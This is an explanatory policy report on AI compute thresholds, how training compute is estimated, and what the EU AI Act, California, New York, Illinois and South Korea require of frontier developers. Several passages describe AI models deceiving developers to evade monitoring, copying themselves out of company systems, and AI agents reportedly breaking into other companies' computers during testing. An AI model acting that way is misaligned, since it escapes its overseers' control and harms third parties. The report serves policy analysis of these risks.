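# What Crossing an AI Compute Threshold Should Require: Reporting, Testing, Audits, Licences or a Pause

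## What is a compute threshold, and what can crossing one set off?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or a proposal, above which a rule applies to an AI model or its developer. It is measured in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The first such threshold came in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting duties for models above 10^26 operations, according to the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold one-tenth as high, at 10^25 operations, and attaches more duties to it.

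A compute threshold identifies a small group of models but does not specify what their developers must do. Proposals range from filing a notice to stopping work altogether.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. If training compute is the distance a car has travelled, FLOP per second is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, take the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25, which is why developers use thousands at once.

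Developers can work out the total before they start. A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A study for the European Commission's research centre, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, derives the usual estimate. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter. Working back from the error, to find how each parameter should change, takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

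training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both its parameter count (405 billion) and the number of tokens it was trained on (15.6 trillion).

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. The model therefore lies above a line of 10^25, by a factor of almost four, and below a line of 10^26. Erben and colleagues also report a more detailed calculation, which allows for the extra work that long texts cause, and it comes to 4.06 × 10^25. A discrepancy of about 6% hardly matters when the lines in use are a factor of ten apart. (Some models activate only part of their parameters for each token. For those, the formula counts only the active ones.)

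A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they achieve in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations a second, and language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of top speed. At 40%, that cluster would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for a large run. Across 23 pairs of estimates, they found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

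Deciding which operations to count is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on general data, and ignore the fine-tuning that follows. In 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, the count includes all compute meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The choice matters more now than it did, because the Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training, according to Erben and colleagues.

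Many developers publish too little for either route, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates their models' compute from test scores instead. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Several others had no numerical estimate, so more may have passed 10^26, but a tenfold change in the threshold clearly made a large difference to how many developers a regulator had to deal with. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 for roughly that reason. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission had not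 committed to an update by April 2026, and tens more models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators want to find the models that could do serious harm, and compute has some practical advantages as a proxy for that risk.

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips and plan the run. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before pre-training begins. That gives a regulator a chance to ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model.

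Compute use could also be checked from outside the company. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour and could confirm a total without seeing the model's design or data, but this is not yet common practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of confirming those figures or detecting undeclared runs.

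The most important advantage, and the most disputed, is that compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes in predicting text. Fewer errors tend to go with better performance on real tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute correlates only imperfectly with error, as does error with capability and capability with risk. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out attacks and how well society copes with them.

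Training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including letting it compute for longer before it answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can fail. Some dangerous models will therefore fall below any compute threshold.

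Compute is also a useful measure because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. These figures assume what they call a rather optimistic rental rate and leave out staff and earlier experiments. A threshold that high exempts university groups and most start-ups, at least until computation gets cheaper.

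*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains why testing models for dangerous abilities, the obvious alternative to a compute threshold, works badly as a first step in deciding which models to regulate. A test needs a finished model, so the developer has to spend the money to build one before knowing whether the law will apply. Evaluators have no standard method, so two of them can reach different answers about the same model. Failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. And a developer that knows which test determines whether its model is regulated can train the model to do badly on it.

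### A first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an "initial filter". Crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to examine the risks. The findings should then determine what the developer must do to reduce those risks. They make an exception for a few precautions that make sense before the findings are in, provided the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. The general principle is that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. Other fields also use initial filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a full assessment of ecological risk only after finding that a contaminant has passed a set concentration.

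Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, place the compute threshold beside two others.

| Threshold | What it limits | An example | What they would use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | 10^26 FLOP | Picking out models for scrutiny, oversight and some precautions |
| Capability | What the model can do | Useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Deciding when further safety measures are necessary, up to a pause |
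| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | A maximum rise in the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage | Helping to set the capability thresholds, and informing decisions directly |

In principle, they would prefer risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that reliably, so for now they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. They think compute alone should never determine whether a company may go ahead.

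Koessler is an author of both papers, and Heim is also an author of the Commission's study, so agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. But *Beyond Training* (2026) still keeps the thresholds as a "useful pre-screen", although it is mostly about how little they cover once a model is in use.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of being able to halt AI development, would have the compute threshold itself trigger a pause, instead of using it as a first filter before a later decision. It argues that capability tests cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose, so they should serve only to recalibrate the threshold over time. The disagreement is about how much to trust the tests. Waiting for the results is reasonable if the worry is a danger that a good test would reveal, but somebody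 worried about a danger that no test yet detects may prefer the compute threshold, even though it is a crude measure.

### Who, what and when

Any rule built on a threshold must specify who is covered, what they must do and when they must do it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the first two choices, which match entities to obligations, as the basic design problem of regulation. Heim and Koessler divide the problem into five questions about the risks to counter, the models that could pose them, the metric, the level of the threshold and the requirements. The first four determine who is covered. None is specifically about timing, although timing can determine whether a requirement is useful. A permit to train, for example, is useless once training is over, and the finished model can't be tested until then.

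The choices are separable. Two legislators could both pick 10^26 FLOP and have one ask for a letter and the other for a halt. Six duties recur in the laws and proposals, here from lightest to heaviest:

1. Reporting: the developer tells a public authority about the model, its training and the steps taken to secure it.
2. Dangerous-capability tests: the developer or an outside body finds out whether the model could do, or help someone do, something gravely harmful.
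3. Misuse safeguards: the developer keeps dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, for instance by training the model to refuse, filtering requests or limiting who has access.
4. Alignment audits: examiners look at what the model tends to do, and at whether it has aims its developer did not intend.
5. Licensing: the developer needs permission before it trains the model or releases it.
6. A pause: the developer stops training or using the model, for a time or until it meets some condition.

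The measures are ordered roughly by how much of the decision they take away from the developer. But a licence that an office grants automatically would constrain a developer less than a thorough audit.

Proposals often combine several requirements. A framework from the US senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would have required notice, evaluation and a licence before release. The proposed US Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required registration and benchmark tests for models in a lower compute tier, and a safety plan and permit for those in a higher one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes allowing only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems. Some proposals catalogued in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* add a compute ceiling above which nobody may train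 or deploy a model, with narrow exceptions such as for a multinational consortium working on safety.

### Two dangers

Much of the argument over these duties is about the danger each is meant to address. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, as when a hacker uses a model to attack a power grid. Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a system whose confident answers pass human checks even though it knows they are wrong.

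Shah and colleagues use "knows" very broadly, to include a bias the model picked up in training or a case where training led it to treat a harmful action as good. Someone can worry about misalignment in this sense without thinking that a model wants anything in the way a person does.

They separate misuse from misalignment because the remedies differ. To prevent misuse, a developer checks whether the model has a dangerous ability and, if it does, keeps ill-intentioned people from using it. To guard against misalignment, the developer tries to train the model well and, in case that fails, limits its access as it would for an untrusted insider. Some measures, especially monitoring, serve both purposes, and some incidents would involve both dangers, such as a misaligned system recruiting a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers.

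The remedies for misalignment and misuse can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, regard both dangers as potentially catastrophic and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A system that faithfully does what people ask is also more useful to people with terrible aims. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Until such methods exist, a duty that lowers one risk may raise the other.

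Measuring training compute doesn't require a view on whether AI systems have goals. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train whether or not it has anything one could call a goal, so people who find the idea absurd can accept the same threshold as people who worry about it. Reporting requires almost no view on the question either. Misuse safeguards assume only that some people have bad intentions, but an alignment audit makes sense only if a model might have harmful tendencies of its own that are worth looking for. A licence or a pause could be a response to either concern.

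That suggests why people who agree on where to set the threshold still disagree about what crossing it should require. Some may be thinking of misuse and others of misalignment. Is that what divides them, and what should a developer have to do once its model crosses the threshold?

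## What must a developer do today after crossing a threshold?

As of December 2026, three laws in force impose duties based on training compute: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. None of the five requires permission to train or release a model, or imposes an automatic pause. Most of the duties are paperwork: notices, safety plans, test summaries and incident reports. The EU law also requires developers to reduce the risks they find, and the European Commission can intervene if they don't.

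### Where the American number came from

The three state laws share a threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws through June 2026, traces the American use of compute thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order was revoked in January 2025, but the state laws use the same number.

The order required any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations to keep the federal government informed about the training, the measures protecting it from theft and sabotage, and who held the model's weights (its parameters). The company also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, but the order set no standard for those results. Its definition of a dangerous model covered both misuse (helping non-experts make weapons or enabling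 powerful cyberattacks) and misalignment (evading human control by deception).

A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. These models are far smaller than general ones but could matter more to somebody designing a pathogen. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations by its developer's count, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. The later state laws have no biological threshold. They cover only models designed for general use, so they exclude specialised biology models however much compute those took, which is a loss for anybody worried mainly about biological misuse.

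No federal requirement has replaced the order. According to CSIS, a June 2026 executive order created only a voluntary way for companies to give the government access to models before release.

### The European Union, above 10^25

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which would make it a model with systemic risk. According to *Article 51*, the European Commission's guide to that part of the Act, the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, so a model below the threshold can be covered too. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data.

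A developer can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk despite the compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This may become easier with time, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model at 10^25 is now far behind those. Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, as Mishcon de Reya sets out.

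The developer's first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act's preamble, developers are expected to know this before the model is complete. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know one to three weeks before pre-training begins. If so, the notice could arrive at about the time training starts, months before there is a finished model to test. Notification serves both concerns equally, because the regulator only learns from it which developers to watch.

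Article 55 of the Act then adds four continuing duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

These are broad phrases, and a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 makes them more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first is a misuse risk. Cyber offence is mostly one too, although an AI agent could also attack computers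 without anybody telling it to. Loss of control is the misalignment risk, for which the Code directs developers to consider a model's tendencies, such as deception, as well as its abilities. Harmful manipulation could be either, depending on whether a person or the model is behind it.

Evaluation and risk reduction under the Code therefore cover both dangers. Cybersecurity is mainly a defence against misuse, because a thief who copies the weights can strip out the safeguards, but signatories must also guard against a model copying itself out of their systems. Incident reports cover both dangers too. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Theft of the weights and a model copying itself out both count as serious cybersecurity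 breaches, so the developer must report them even if nobody has been hurt.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

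The Commission may soon use these powers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by December 6 the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies to its questions, and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. Whether the Act applies is in dispute. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some lawyers argue a research exemption covers the kind of testing in which the break-ins happened. If they are right, the EU's duties on loss of control do not apply in the setting where it has so far come closest to happening.

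### California, New York and Illinois, above 10^26

The three state laws are similar and share many sentences. Each covers "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operations count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which leaves less room for dispute about what to count.

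The duties concern catastrophic risk, which all three laws define in the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways. The first is misuse, where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, the model acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This could be a tool that a criminal left running or a system acting against everyone's wishes. The third is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

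Legislators in three states have put this last case, loss of control, into law alongside biological weapons and applied the same casualty figures to both. This is relevant to who supports which duty.

#### What every frontier developer owes

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report need only list a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Only the last two items have much to do with danger, and they concern misuse. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this rule covers both concerns.

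It must report "critical safety incidents" as well, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- somebody gains access to the weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk actually leads to harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
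- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The list covers both dangers but has some odd gaps. A developer has no duty to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody has yet been hurt. Nor must it report an AI agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers, unless the agent injures someone, causes a catastrophe, or deceives the developer in the way the last item describes. Legislators chose to leave these gaps. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that they narrowed some categories to events that result in harm, in response to opposition. They kept an exception for deception by a model, which is reportable before it hurts anybody, so on this one point the law gives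 earlier warning of misalignment than of misuse.

California and Illinois also bar retaliation against employees who assess or manage these risks and report a danger or a violation. CSIS notes that New York's law has no such protection. Whistleblowers can help with either danger, and they may matter most when only the developer knows what happened.

#### What only large developers owe

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures unreleased weights. Most of these topics are relevant to both concerns. The one most clearly about misalignment is risk from internal use, which includes a model "circumventing oversight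 mechanisms".

Legislators left the content of the framework to the developer. The California committee's analysis calls the approach "very light-touch" and explains that the developer only has to say whether and how it assesses and manages the risks. The developer may write that it uses outside evaluators rarely, or not at all. But once it has published the framework, it must follow it and can be fined for a breach.

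The developer's transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. Cal OES, the California emergency office that receives these summaries, links to a confidential portal for them on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public. The duty to report on internal use is especially relevant to misalignment, because a model could work against its developer before any customer uses it.

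*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law's design as trusting companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check what they disclose. It presents the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws. Judged on its text alone, the law relies much more on trust than on verification, because the emergency office receives reports but is given no power to inspect or test a model. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

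#### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the text of the 2025 act with one much closer to California's law. New York still requires slightly more than California. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including reporting requirements. The law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research.

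New York also requires large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer only has to name its owners, offices and contacts and pay its share of the state office's costs. This differs from a licence because the law provides no grounds for refusing a statement if the model is dangerous. Registration is already open, and on November 17 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

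The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, contains a similar registration duty and adds an annual audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the registration duty and whistleblower protections begin in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements in 2028. The transparency report has no separate start date, so for a year a large developer may have to summarise assessments made "pursuant to" a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, the developer's Californian framework will probably suffice.

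### South Korea, and the five laws together

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on January 22, 2026. The government set the compute threshold for its safety duties at 10^26 operations by decree. The duties apply only if a system crosses that threshold, uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way of monitoring and responding to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The wording is general enough to cover misuse and misalignment, but doesn't single out either. Developers face a small fine if they ignore an order to correct a violation, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

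| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Deadlines | Maximum fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, or by designation | None | Notify; evaluate; reduce risks; report incidents; secure the model | Notification: 2 weeks. Incidents: 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | All: basic transparency report, incident reports. Large: framework, risk summaries | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent. Internal-use summaries: every 3 months | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
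| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Above 10^26 | Same | As California, without whistleblower protection. Large: also register | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent. Registration: every 2 years | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Above 10^26 | Same | As California. Large: also register and, from 2028, have an annual audit | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent. Registration: yearly | As New York |
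| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further conditions on technology and risk | None for the safety duties | Assess and reduce risks; monitor accidents; submit results to the ministry | Duties last throughout the system's life | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order |

### What the Illinois audit checks

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a law firm's guide, describes SB 315 as the first American law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law that contains the framework and transparency duties. Because that section requires the developer to follow its own framework, the auditor will mostly compare what the company did with what it published. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)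 also highlights the assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to running a certain biology test before every release, and to adding safeguards if a model scores above 80%. Its new model scores 70%. The auditor confirms that staff ran the test, recorded the result and had the right executive sign off, and finds nothing wrong. Even if the test was poor, or a more skilful tester could have got 85% out of the same model, the auditor would have no duty to mention it, because neither would be a deviation from the framework. An outside evaluator judging the risk would run their own tests on the model, consider whether 80% was a sensible cutoff, and say whether they agreed that the model was safe enough to release.

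The same goes for misalignment. If the framework says that the company reviews a sample of its model's internal work for attempts to get around monitoring, the auditor can check that the reviews took place. But the law doesn't require the auditor to find out whether the reviewers would have noticed a model that was hiding something.

This kind of audit can favour companies that promise little. A company with a vague framework will find it easy to follow, while one with a strict framework may have to publish a deviation over a missed step that didn't affect safety. The ban on misleading statements offers some protection, and so does publishing the framework, since outsiders can criticise a weak framework even if the auditor can't.

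There is still a reasonable case for auditing procedure. Without such an audit, only a company's own staff know whether it keeps its promises. Two competent auditors should also usually agree on whether a company ran a test on a certain date, whereas two evaluators may well disagree about how dangerous a model is. The law's rules on independence are fairly strict. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, although the developer can forbid copying or insist that the work happens on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state.

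California's bill at one point required independent audits from 2030, and New York's began with a third-party requirement, but both requirements were dropped before the bills became law. The EU's Act doesn't require outside evaluation either, but its Code of Practice does, with exceptions for models similar to ones already found safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. Those evaluators test the model itself, and the Commission can too under its new powers. The EU's rules therefore allow for an outside judgement of the risk, whereas under Illinois law a developer can pass every audit without anyone from outside having tested its model.

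### Two invented developers

The first company has €2 billion in annual revenue. It has just trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells the model in Europe and the United States. It has never trained a larger model.

The model is at three times the EU threshold, so the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. If it breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to €60 million, which is 3% of its €2 billion revenue. The company has no duties under the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, because its model is at 30% of their threshold of 10^26 operations. It could use another 7 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without exceeding that threshold. Its revenue makes no difference, because the revenue test applies only to developers that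 have already crossed the compute threshold. South Korea's safety duties don't apply either.

The other company is a start-up with no revenue, and it used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its model. At the rental rate that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, renting the chips for that run would cost about $140 million, which a company funded by investors could plausibly spend.

The EU treats the start-up much as it treats the established company, because its law has no revenue test. The start-up has no revenue, so the ceiling on its fine is €15 million rather than 3 per cent of revenue. South Korea's duties would apply if the model also met the conditions on technology and risk. In the American states, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, and in California and Illinois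 it must also follow the whistleblower rules. It does not need a framework, a summary of catastrophic risks, a report on internal use, registration or an audit. The civil penalties for failing to publish a document or report an incident apply only to large developers, so the start-up does not face them.

Commercial success would not change the start-up's legal status immediately. If it releases the model in March 2027 and earns $2 billion by December, it becomes a large developer only on January 1, 2028, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. The Illinois audit duty would begin 90 days later, at the end of March, when customers would have been using the model for a year.

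The revenue test spares small companies an expense they might not be able to afford and gives regulators fewer documents to read. But a company's revenue has little to do with the danger that someone will misuse its model or that the model will evade its control. A terrorist who gets help from a start-up's model is just as dangerous if the start-up has no sales, and a model may be more likely to evade control at a firm with few security staff. California's legislators partly conceded this in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

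## What do capability tests and misuse safeguards establish?

The EU requires developers above its threshold to test their models and reduce the risks they find, and the American state laws make large developers publish whatever approach they take. How much safety this buys depends on what a test or a safeguard can show. For misuse, the danger is roughly a product:

expected harm = people who try × each person's chance of success × harm from one success

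A model matters mainly through the chance of success, and only for people who can get its help, so access is a fourth factor.

In an invented example, 100 people attempt a certain kind of attack each year. Without AI, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and a success kills 500 people, so the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. A new model raises the chance to 4 in 1,000 for anyone who can use it freely. If all 100 can, the expected toll rises to 200, which is 150 more than without the model. If safeguards keep 90 of them from getting any useful help, those 90 still have a 1 in 1,000 chance and the other 10 have a 4 in 1,000 chance. The expected toll is then 65, or 15 more than without the model. If a thief posts the model's weights online, the added toll returns to 150. If the weights stay secure but another 50 people attempt the attack because they have heard about the model, the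 added toll is about 48, even though the safeguards still stop nine in ten people from getting useful help.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that developers estimate the risk that exists without their model and the risk with the model released and its safeguards in place, then take the difference. To assess the safeguards, testers measure how long it takes to get past them, and the developer estimates how many would-be attackers would put in that much effort.

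| Factor | Where evidence comes from | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | Police and intelligence work, not tests of the model | Fear of getting caught |
| Who gets the model's help | Attempts to break the safeguards or steal the model | Refusals, classifiers, identity checks, staged access, protection of the weights |
| Chance of success | Question sets, expert comparisons, agent tasks, uplift trials | Filtering of training data |
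| Harm from one success | Exercises with experts, studies of past attacks | Disease surveillance, stockpiles, better-defended infrastructure |

Dangerous-capability tests mostly help estimate the chance that an attempted attack would succeed. They can't show how many people want to commit mass murder, so even a perfect test would leave much to guesswork. Most measures against the harm itself are outside an AI developer's control. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislators, devotes its second half to these measures and warns that they take years to build.

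### Testing whether a model could help

The cheapest test is a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in work with viruses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used versions of such tests in which each question came with four to ten statements, and a correct answer had to pick out all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

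A score on such a test means little without a comparison. Experts who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and could consult anything except language models and colleagues, averaged 22% on the virology test. A model that scores 40% therefore does better on these problems than the average expert, even though 40% looks like a low score.

Cybersecurity tests can be more realistic, because the harmful act itself happens on a computer. In an agent task, testers give the model a program with a flaw, tools for examining and running code, and a goal such as taking control of the program. The model works through many steps by itself, and the testers check whether the attack worked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document it published about the model's tests and safeguards, reports that the model did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the company's cyber tests,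 including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Success on such a task is strong evidence that the model can attack that program, but weaker evidence that it could damage a bank or power company, which also has staff, backups and alarms.

The gap between knowing how to do something and being able to do it is wider in biology, so researchers run uplift trials. They recruit people similar to those they worry might misuse a model, give some the model and the rest only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do the same task.

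Zhang and colleagues ran a study entirely on computers. Ten people without a science background answered sets of questions, alternating between working with and without AI models. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks either with or without models, and most did only one task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the virology test, novices with models averaged 28%, compared with 22% for experts. Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the paper containing the key method.

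The largest public trial in a physical laboratory found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

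Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference too small to show any effect. More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they usually got further through each procedure before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean they hindered people, to 2.6.

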